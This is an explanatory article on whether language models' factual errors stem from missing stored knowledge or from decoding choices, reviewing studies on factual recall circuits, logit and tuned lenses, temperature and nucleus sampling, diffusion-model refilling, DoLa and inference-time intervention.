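# How stored knowledge and decoding together determine the factual accuracy of language models

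## What a model stores and how it turns that into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold many facts in some form. Given the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model will continue with "German".

There are two broad explanations for a false continuation. The weights may not store the fact, or they may store it but the steps that turn them into a finished sentence produce a different answer. A user cannot tell which happened, since both produce a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it. Researchers can sometimes tell by altering the model's internal computations, but following their experiments requires a rough idea of how those computations work.

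### From a question to one token

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Washington" may begin with the token "Wash"). OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers still study because anyone can download it, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector called an embedding, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers.

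The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. At every token position a layer does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms what has gathered at the position. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

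The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which all layers communicate, where whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so within the question, only the last token has access to the whole question, and the model has to form its answer there. After the final layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state at that position and a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a raw score. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) write this score as the product of the length of the token's vector, which never changes, and how far the hidden state extends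 in that vector's direction, which depends on the question. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A decoding rule now picks one token. The program appends it to the text and runs the computation for the next position, repeating these steps until the model emits a token that marks the end. The hidden states over the question don't change, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones. But every new position attends to the tokens already chosen, including any bad ones.

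### Picking from the probabilities

Training determines the probabilities. The decoding rule is a separate setting, and whoever runs the model can change it without touching a single weight.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature, a number t, reshapes them before the draw:

p(token) = exp(logit / t) ÷ the sum of exp(logit / t) over all tokens

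A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it; as t approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They traced the incoherence of text sampled from the full distribution to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together hold substantial probability. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities, and samples from the set. The set shrinks to one or two tokens when the model's distribution is peaked and can grow to about a thousand when it is flat. The researchers wanted stories and articles that neither repeat themselves nor ramble, which is a different goal from getting facts right, such as a person's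 birthplace.

### Where the fact comes from

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". It has a subject (Beats Music), a relation (ownership) and an attribute to find (Apple). The standard account of how a transformer finds it comes largely from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on roughly 1,200 prompts each, and described three steps:

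1. In the early and middle layers, the MLPs enrich the hidden state over the subject's last token with all sorts of material associated with the subject.
2. Information about the relation travels to the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position extract from the enriched subject the one attribute that the relation calls for.

Most of the evidence comes from disabling parts of a model and measuring how its predictions change. Geva and colleagues cut the attention links from the last position to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Cutting the links to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted attribute by up to 60%. Cutting the links to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%. That drop was largest at earlier layers, which is why relation comes before extraction in the list.

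When the subject's hidden state was translated into vocabulary tokens, close to half of the top 50 in the upper layers were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention sublayers in the same way cut it by less than 30%. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the attribute first at the last position. In those cases the attribute's average rank in the subject's hidden state was only about 1,000th, so attention was selecting the attribute, not just copying a finished answer.

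However, the model answered all of those prompts correctly, so the account describes only successful recall. It does not show which step is responsible when recall fails.

More recent work complicates this picture. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the matching state from another to see how the output changes. They ran the Merkel prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B while feeding some layers the states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", those layers were dispensable. Over 2,000 prompts per model, the models finished processing the subject by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, on average. This processing usually took several layers, often with gaps between them, and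 in about 80% of cases a second, deeper set of layers could produce the same attribute. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use these backup layers when there is no intervention. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), which studies facts whose answer depends on the year, adds that possible answers compete both in the subject's state and at the last position.

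Researchers also disagree about which part of the model stores facts. The usual view treats the MLP weights as a lookup table. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer can instead store facts in its token embeddings and use the MLP as a general-purpose selector. When they gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the frozen MLP worked on new facts. This is a toy setting, however, and Geva and colleagues had found that the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J hold fairly few attributes compared with the upper layers. The disagreement matters less for the question of storage versus decoding, because embeddings are also weights and the facts are stored in the weights either way.

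### Reading the layers in between

Before Geva and colleagues translated mid-layer states into vocabulary, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had introduced the technique as the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and puts it through the output map that normally receives only the final layer's state. This produces a ranked list of tokens for every layer, roughly what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

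In GPT-2, the lists from early layers often look like nonsense. Later lists contain words of the right part of speech, then sensible guesses, and the word the model finally ranks first is often near the top well before the last layer. Reading intermediate layers this way works because each layer adds to a shared vector, so a given direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer.

The format of hidden states changes somewhat between layers, so Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a small linear correction for each layer. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the corrected lens gave interpretable results before layer 21, while the plain logit lens did not. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), instead averages the effect of a small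 change in a hidden state on present and later outputs over a thousand prompts. It may not suit small models. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that it did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

All these tools show that a token is decodable, meaning that a particular method can recover it from a hidden state, but the model may not use it. The tools can also miss information that the model does use; nostalgebraist warned from the start that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

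### Paths across layers and paths across tokens

Lens readouts from the first layer to the last form a sort of path. Belrose and colleagues write of a "prediction trajectory", and Hochman and colleagues of a "computation path". Each path covers the computation of a single token and involves no randomness, since the same weights and preceding text produce the same hidden states, apart from rounding errors.

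A decoding path is the series of tokens chosen so far in one answer, together with the hidden states that the model computes from them. Chance affects the path, because a sampler can draw a different token on each run, and everything afterwards depends on the draw. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the British head of state. An answer that opens with "The current year is 2021" is likely to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that opens with 2024 is likely to name King Charles.

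The first token of an answer seems to matter a lot for both kinds of path. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to find the layer at which each token of a correctly recalled answer emerges. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. So the first token takes the most computation, and the rest take less once it has been produced. Presumably a wrong first token does a lot of harm, but data on correct answers cannot show that.

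Write q for the question and y₁ for the first token of the answer. Then

P(correct | q) = Σ P(y₁ | q) × P(correct | q, y₁), summed over all possible first tokens y₁

By the law of total probability, a model's chance of answering correctly is the chance that the decoding rule picks a given opening, multiplied by the chance that the answer comes out right from there, summed over all possible openings. Bigelow and colleagues use a more general version, which splits the text at any token and tracks any outcome.

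Suppose, to invent a case, that the question asks who wrote an obscure novel, and the author is one Margaret Ellery. The model gives "Margaret" a probability of 0.4 and "John" 0.6. After "Margaret" it supplies the right surname 90% of the time. After "John" the answer ends up right 2% of the time, when the text happens to correct itself midway. Sampling then gives

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.372

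or 37.2% correct. Greedy decoding opens with "John" every time and fails. If someone forces the answer to begin with "Margaret", accuracy is 90%. The weights are the same in all three cases. The table applies different rules to the first name only and leaves the rest of the answer to ordinary sampling.

| Rule for the first name | Chance of "Margaret" | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 2% |
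| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.5 | 0 | 2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 29.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 37.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.45 | 41.6% |
| "Margaret" forced | 1 | 90% |

(A high temperature looks good here only because the example has two candidates. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, much of the probability it frees up goes to junk.)

Greedy decoding can make this mistake even when the correct answer is the most probable complete answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. "Margaret Ellery" has a probability of 0.36. If no surname after "John" gets more than 0.3, the most probable wrong name has a probability of at most 0.18, but greedy decoding still chooses "John" first and gives a wrong name. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives this mismatch as one reason not to judge what a model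 knows by a single generated answer.

Suppose a second model never learned who wrote the novel. It may also open with "Margaret" 40% of the time, but the right surname follows in perhaps 1% of those cases, and never after "John". Sampling then gives the right answer 0.4% of the time, and forcing the right first name raises this to 1%. Because the formula is a weighted average over the possible first tokens, no way of choosing the first token can raise this model's accuracy above 1%.

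The gap between the two models under plain sampling, 37.2% against 0.4%, is a knowledge effect because it comes from what the weights store. Within the first model, the figure is 2% after "John" and 90% after "Margaret". This gap is a path effect, since the weights and question are fixed and only the chosen token differs.

Real cases are harder to interpret. The weights determine both factors in the formula, so further training that only raised the probability of "Margaret" from 0.4 to 0.7 would raise accuracy to 63.6% without improving the model's predictions after the first name. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether such a model has learned a fact or only lost a bias towards the name John. Forcing the first token also gives the model a hint. If the training data contained only a few novelists called Margaret, the name alone would narrow the options, even for a model that had never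 connected any of them with this book, so some of the 90% could be good guessing.

Experimenters can separate the effects of stored knowledge from those of decoding in several ways. Probing and patching require access to a model's internals, so much of the evidence from these methods comes from open models of modest size.

- Change the decoding rule, keep the weights and the prompt, and see whether accuracy moves.
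- Train a probe, a small classifier, on the hidden states and check whether it can identify the right answer when the output is wrong.
- Vary the context, for example by rewording or reformatting the question, so that the fact stays the same while the computation leading to it changes.
- Supply part of the answer, such as its first token, and let the model finish.
- Patch activations from a run that succeeded into a run that failed.
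- Toggle reasoning, so that the model answers the same simple question with and without writing out intermediate steps first.

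## Changing only the sampling rule

The simplest way to look for a path effect is to change only how the program samples tokens. A 2022 test of this kind suggested that randomness causes a large share of factual errors. More recent tests on short factual answers show almost no effect on average, at least at ordinary temperatures.

### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters continue an opening sentence. They counted each named entity in the continuation, such as a person or place, as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The largest model's error rate was 33.3% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 20.9% with greedy decoding. The gap was 12 to 16 percentage points at every model size.

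They explain this by where in a sentence the randomness falls. One of their models wrote the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". The first four words could have led to a true sentence, and so could many other openings. After "is", only a few continuations are true. Ordinary nucleus sampling uses the same p throughout, so it allows as much risk at "Lutheran" as at the opening word.

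Factual-nucleus sampling, the method they proposed, shrinks p as the sentence goes on:

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is a decay factor and ω is a floor. After each full stop, t resets to 1. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.81, then 0.73, and so on to 0.31 at the eleventh token. It then stays at 0.30 for the rest of the sentence. At 0.30, the method is greedy whenever the top token has a probability of at least 30%, because that token alone fills the set. With λ = 0.5, the threshold reaches 0.30 at the third token.

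The results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model show that each part of the formula corrects a side effect of the previous one. Diversity is the number of distinct four-token sequences relative to length, and repetition is how often a continuation ends in a loop.

| Decoding rule | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
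| Decay only (λ = 0.9) | 41.1% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |

Factual-nucleus sampling gets most of greedy decoding's accuracy with far fewer loops, but it reduces diversity. Lowering p for the whole sentence also reduces errors, but factual-nucleus sampling made fewer errors at equal diversity. This is the best evidence that randomness late in a sentence does more harm than randomness early in it.

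These continuations don't answer a fixed question, which weakens the comparison. Text that loops introduces few new names, while sampled text moves on to new subjects and has more chances to make an error. So the decoding rule changed what the model wrote about as well as how accurately it wrote. The error measure is also rough. It correlated well with the judgments of one of the researchers (−0.77) but less well with a majority vote that included two crowd workers (−0.46).

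Lee and colleagues also trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia. They put the article's title in front of each sentence and computed the training loss only on the second half of the sentence. Errors fell from 52.4% to 31.6% under nucleus sampling and from 42.1% to 23.6% under factual-nucleus sampling. Training therefore lowered the error rate by about 20 points, while changing the decoding rule lowered it by 8 to 10. Further training on plain Wikipedia text, without the titles or the altered loss, had almost no effect. Exposure to the facts was evidently not enough, and the model also had to learn to connect them with their subjects.

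### When temperature breaks the text itself

Questions with one checkable answer avoid the problem of shifting subjects. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam. Each model ran at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

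That looks like a large path effect, and by definition it is one. But the models did not start choosing wrong options more often. In the six fragile models, the share of responses with a wrong final answer stayed flat or fell, while the share that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points. A typical failure by Llama-3.1-8B opens with a sensible calculation and ends in a string of unrelated words. Only 19 of its 150 MMLU-Pro responses at 1.3 ended with the required answer sentence, and those were right 79% of the time, the same as greedy decoding on the same questions. (Not every model held up this well. Completed answers from Hermes-3-8B scored 16 points below greedy decoding, and those from Mistral-7B 21 points below.)

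Answer length explains part of this. If each sampled token has a 0.1% chance of being junk, a five-token answer has a 0.5% chance of containing any, while a 398-token answer, the median length on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.7, has a 33% chance. Every later token then attends to the junk. In line with this, the three models that La Rosa ran up to temperature 2.0 all collapsed, and each did so earlier on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where answers are about half as long.

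If junk tokens are the cause, discarding improbable tokens before the draw should help, and truncation samplers such as nucleus sampling show that it does. At temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.0% on MMLU-Pro without truncation, averaged over versions stored at different precision. Nucleus sampling raised this only to 16.0%, because La Rosa applied it after temperature had flattened the distribution, so the tokens covering 95% of the probability still included a lot of junk. Top-nσ keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. Temperature scales all logits equally, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature. It restored accuracy to 48.8%, about the level at temperature 0.7.

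Truncation improved accuracy little where temperature had not reduced it. Across 96 comparisons on six robust models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain was 3.3 points, though statistical uncertainty means the true gain could be up to 9. At 1.3, three of these models had begun to lose accuracy, and truncation improved their accuracy by as much as 9 points.

Each test used only 50 questions, and all 50 from MMLU-Pro were about business. A second set of 50 from all 14 subject areas reproduced Llama-3.1-8B's collapse. Hermes-3-8B, which has the same base model but was trained differently afterwards, lost 19 points, compared with 38 for Llama-3.1-8B. So how much a given temperature harms a model depends on its weights, even though the harm is to coherence and not recall.

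### Rare facts at temperatures 0 and 1

The closest test for stored knowledge is in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has 1,094 questions about thinly documented details on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models answered without documents or search. "Complete recall" means giving every verified answer and no wrong one.

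Pan and colleagues ran four open-weight models of 31 to 120 billion parameters at temperatures 0 and 1 with all other settings fixed. Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. The rate of outright failure changed by at most 1.4 points, and not always in the same direction. Complete recall across the 32 models in the main experiment ranged from 1.4% to 52.4%, so changing the weights can affect it about a hundred times as much as changing the temperature.

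Two features of the test make it less sensitive than it looks. By default, the models generated reasoning before their answers, which may have let them recover after sampling a wrong token. Also, a model that outputs "26 August" at one temperature and "27 August" at the other gets the same partial credit both times.

Temperature also has a small effect on accuracy when models answer questions about a supplied document. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of them, and a model's accuracy at its best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 points. These results don't measure stored knowledge, however, because the answers were in the documents.

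### The temperature at which a fact breaks

Averages reveal little about any one fact. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) tried to measure how firmly a model holds each fact by raising the sampling temperature until most of its answers are wrong. For each of five models, they collected 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, all of which the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and asked each question ten times per step, limiting answers to five tokens. The breaking temperature, t_b, is the first at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct.

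They combined it with H, the entropy of the answer at the start, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the top ten tokens. H runs from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (evenly spread). The raw score is

f = (1 − H)^d × (t_b + 1) − H ÷ (t_b + 1)

where a larger d penalises uncertainty more heavily. The final score is (f + 1) ÷ (f + 2). A fact with H = 0.2 that breaks at temperature 1 scores 0.71 when d = 1. Facts that survive the whole range get a score of 1.

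With d = 1, average scores ranged from 0.76 for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 0.935 for Qwen-2.5-14B. A fact that breaks can score at most 0.8, so the Qwen model's average means that at least two thirds of the facts tested on it never broke. The smaller LLaMA models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

A fact's breaking temperature depends not only on storage but also on how probability is spread among the wrong tokens and how long the answer is. Suppose the right token of a one-token answer has a probability of 90% at temperature 1. If a single wrong token holds the other 10%, the right token still has 75% at temperature 2, and the fact never breaks. If a thousand wrong tokens share that 10% equally, the right token drops to 40% at temperature 1.4, and the fact counts as broken. When every token has an 80% chance of being right, a one-token answer is right 80% of the time but a four-token answer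 only 41%, so only the longer answer counts as broken. Fastowski and colleagues found that people's names broke most easily and numbers least easily, and they suspect that this is because names take more tokens.

They tested only questions that the model got right at temperature 0, so accuracy could fall but not rise. This excluded any question that greedy decoding gets wrong but sampling would sometimes get right. The steady decline they report therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the flat results of Pan and colleagues.

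### Filling in the answer in a different order

Diffusion language models allow a test that ordinary language models do not. A diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of masked positions. At each step, it predicts tokens for all the masked positions at once and reveals a few, until no masks are left. LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, takes 128 steps and normally reveals the tokens with the highest predicted probability first. Each revealed token stays in place and influences the predictions on both sides of it, so an early mistake can lead the model to fill in the rest of the answer to match.

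Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, ran each question eight times with random reveal orders and measured how much the runs disagreed at each position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the tokens v that appear there

where p(v) is the share of runs that ended with token v. If all eight agree, H is 0. If five give one token and three another, it is 0.66. On a set of texts with marked errors, the 20% of positions with the most disagreement contained 67% of the wrong tokens.

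They then masked the uncertain passages again and had the model refill them, keeping the surrounding text fixed. On 500 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, this corrected 57 answers and made 5 correct ones wrong, raising exact-match accuracy from 51.0% to 61.4% without outside information. The weights did not change, so the 57 corrections are a path effect on factual recall.

Most of the errors remained. Of LLaDA's 245 wrong answers on TriviaQA, 207 showed some disagreement between orders, far more than refilling could correct. A majority vote among the eight runs raised the F1 score (which gives credit for partly matching answers) by an average of only 2.2 points across three question sets, compared with 6.1 for the full method. Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them, presumably because a model that never stored the fact will also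 guess differently from one order to the next.

In the remaining 38 cases, all eight orders produced the same wrong token. Such cases made up 20% of errors on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and 9% on the texts with marked errors. Shah and colleagues class them as gaps in knowledge that need a search to fix. That may be right, but a falsehood learned in training would produce the same result.

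### What an unchanged average can hide

The TriviaQA result gives gains and losses separately, whereas most temperature studies report only the difference between them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, it gives the right answer a probability of 70%. On the other 50, it gives the right answer 30% and one wrong answer 70%. Greedy decoding gets 50 right. Sampling at temperature 1 also gets 50 right on average (35 + 15), but about 30 results change, because it loses about 15 answers that greedy decoding got right and gains about 15 that it missed.

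McNemar's test, which Pan and colleagues used, can't detect gains and losses that cancel out. It only compares the number of losses with the number of gains among the questions whose result changed. One of their models, GPT-OSS-120B, fully recalled two fewer facts at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. That could mean two losses and no gains, or 102 losses and 100 gains, and the test would find no significant difference in either case.

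Such offsetting changes do happen when researchers vary the prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, barely changed average accuracy but changed many individual answers. Some of these changes could be due to chance. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tests for this by adding irrelevant text to prompts, randomly splitting each question's results into two halves, and checking whether the same questions improve or worsen in both. On SimpleQA, the correlation between the halves was 0.40 for GPT-5.5 and 0.90 for Mistral Large 3, so the shifts are partly systematic, and mostly systematic in some models.

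The evidence on temperature itself comes from reasoning tasks. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when to assume that unstated facts are false. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed overall accuracy by less than a point for four models, but DeepSeek Pro's accuracy fell by 16 points on the cases where that assumption switches.

The flat averages show that unlucky sampling at ordinary temperatures can't be the main reason these models fail on rare facts. If it were, greedy decoding would score clearly better.

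These results don't rule out correct answers that the model can generate but almost never does. Suppose that on a tenth of the 1,094 questions, the right first token has a probability of 1%, and the right answer follows it 90% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 would then add about one correct answer, while supplying the right first token would add nearly a hundred. Finding such answers by sampling takes many draws, and Gekhman and colleagues made 1,000 per question.

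Temperature also does not change the ranking of the next tokens. If the model scores a wrong name highest at the first answer token, that name remains the most likely to be sampled at every temperature.

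## Decoding methods that use the model's intermediate layers

When a model ranks a wrong name first, a decoding rule can correct it only by reordering the candidates, which requires information beyond the final probabilities. Two methods from 2023 take this information from the intermediate layers. Both treat some factual errors as failures to use information in the hidden states, and both produced large gains on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A 2025 re-test of one method, DoLa, found no clear gain on most of the models tested.

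### Subtracting an early layer from the last one

A model asked for the capital of Washington state may answer "Seattle" instead of "Olympia". *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) suggests that "Seattle" is probable from the early layers on, presumably because it fits the sentence, while "Olympia" gains probability only in the upper layers, where more factual knowledge affects the prediction. If so, the change in a token's probability between an early layer and the last is a better guide to the correct answer than its final probability.

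DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) repeats four steps for every token of the answer:

1. Put the hidden states of several earlier layers through the output map, as the logit lens does. This gives one probability distribution per layer.
2. Choose the layer whose distribution P differs most from the final distribution Q. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½ Σ P log(P/A) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/A), where A is the average of P and Q. It is 0 when the two are identical.
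3. Keep only the tokens whose final probability is at least α times that of the top token. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1.
4. Score each remaining token x by log q_final(x) − log q_early(x), and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

Suppose the probabilities are as follows, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens.

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Score | New probability |
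|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 87.5% |
| Tacoma | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 3.69 | 0 (fails step 3) |

Ordinary greedy decoding picks "Seattle", while DoLa picks "Olympia", whose probability has risen sevenfold. "Tacoma" has risen fortyfold and would have the highest score, but it is excluded because its final probability is below the threshold of 0.05. Without this threshold in step 3, the method would often choose tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

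Chuang and colleagues chose the layer whose predictions differed most from the final layer's because they expected most of the factual content to enter after it. When LLaMA-7B generated a sentence about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle of the network. The researchers limited the candidate layers to one block of the network, which they picked for each task using validation questions. They used the top block for TruthfulQA and the bottom block for longer passages.

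"DoLa: Decoding by Contrasting Layers Improves Factuality in Large Language Models" tested four LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. With DoLa, the share of written TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, from 26.9% to 40.8% in the smallest model. Gains on FACTOR, where a model has to pick the one accurate continuation of a passage, were between 0.2 and 3.7 points.

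The combined score can rise even when fewer answers are true, because "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. In the 33-billion-parameter model, DoLa reduced such refusals from 38.1% to 8.2%. The share of true answers also fell, from 62.5% to 56.4%, yet the combined score rose by 17 points, the largest gain of the four models. On a question about the effects of red shoes, for example, DoLa replaced a refusal with a false claim. In the two smallest models, where refusals were already rare without DoLa, the share of true answers rose by 10 points or more.

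### Shifting attention heads towards true statements

*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI; Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) changes the hidden states from which the model computes its output probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves. It first looks for attention heads whose outputs differ between true and false statements. Li and colleagues combined the TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs, and ran each through LLaMA-7B. For every head, they trained a probe to predict whether the answer was true from the head's output at the last token. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time.

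They then took the 48 best of the model's 1,024 heads. For each, they computed the average output over true answers and over false ones, and the direction θ from the false average to the true one. While the model writes, a program changes each selected head's output at every token:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is the strength, normally 15. A random direction had almost no effect on the answers.

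In the main result, inference-time intervention (ITI) doubled the share of true and informative answers from Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's share from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5% without ITI. Combining the two gave 51.4%. If the intervention strength α is too high, the model increasingly answers "I have no comment".

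ITI also helped a little outside TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and had it choose between the right answer and a plausible false one. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The model did not have to come up with the answer itself in either test.

### The re-test

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models of 7 to 72 billion parameters from seven families. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news passages of FACTOR. For each model they searched over blocks of layers and values of α and reported the best combination, which, if anything, favours DoLa.

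The table gives six of the ten as percentages. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single correct option gets the highest score. MC2 applies to questions with several correct options and measures the share of the total probability that those options receive.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
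| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

DoLa clearly improved TruthfulQA scores only for Llama 1 and Pythia, and on FACTOR only Llama 1 gained more than about a point. Even Llama 1's gain on TruthfulQA's MC1 metric depended on removing the plausibility filter. With the filter at its original setting (α = 0.1), Llama 1 scored 25.5%, no better than without DoLa.

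Chuang and colleagues had reported a much larger rise in MC2 for Llama 1, from 41% to 64%. Da Silva and colleagues traced the difference to the scoring. An option's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Ordinary log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token can't raise the total. The original evaluation added up the raw differences from step 4 without the softmax, and these can be positive. A two-token option scoring 3 per token then gets 6, while a six-token option scoring 2 per token gets 12. The right answer in TruthfulQA is often the longest, so this bias toward longer options raises MC2.

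They confirmed this by leaving out the early layer. They made all of Llama 1's final logits positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. This gave an MC2 score of 61.5%, compared with 61.8% for DoLa with the original scoring. Factual knowledge is therefore not needed to explain most of the multiple-choice gain.

The scoring error does not affect the written answers, which the model generates one token at a time. Da Silva and colleagues couldn't repeat that part of the experiment because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 models that graded the answers.

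### Do facts emerge gradually?

DoLa can only correct an answer if the wrong token is more probable than the right one at the early layer and the right one catches up later. Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions across layers. Both probabilities were very low through most of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer.

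This removes the basis for the contrast. Suppose "Seattle" and "Olympia" both have a probability of 0.001 at the early layer and end at 0.50 and 0.35, as before. Their scores are 6.2 and 5.9, so "Seattle" ranks first, because subtracting the same amount from both doesn't change their order.

Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens mostly shows very common words in the early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens, which are punctuation marks and words like "the" and "of", are the top prediction at the first layer more than 75% of the time, but make up only about a third of final predictions. Later layers replace about 80% of these early guesses. Early-layer distributions that favour such tokens contain little information that could help a decoding method choose between two possible factual answers, such as two cities.

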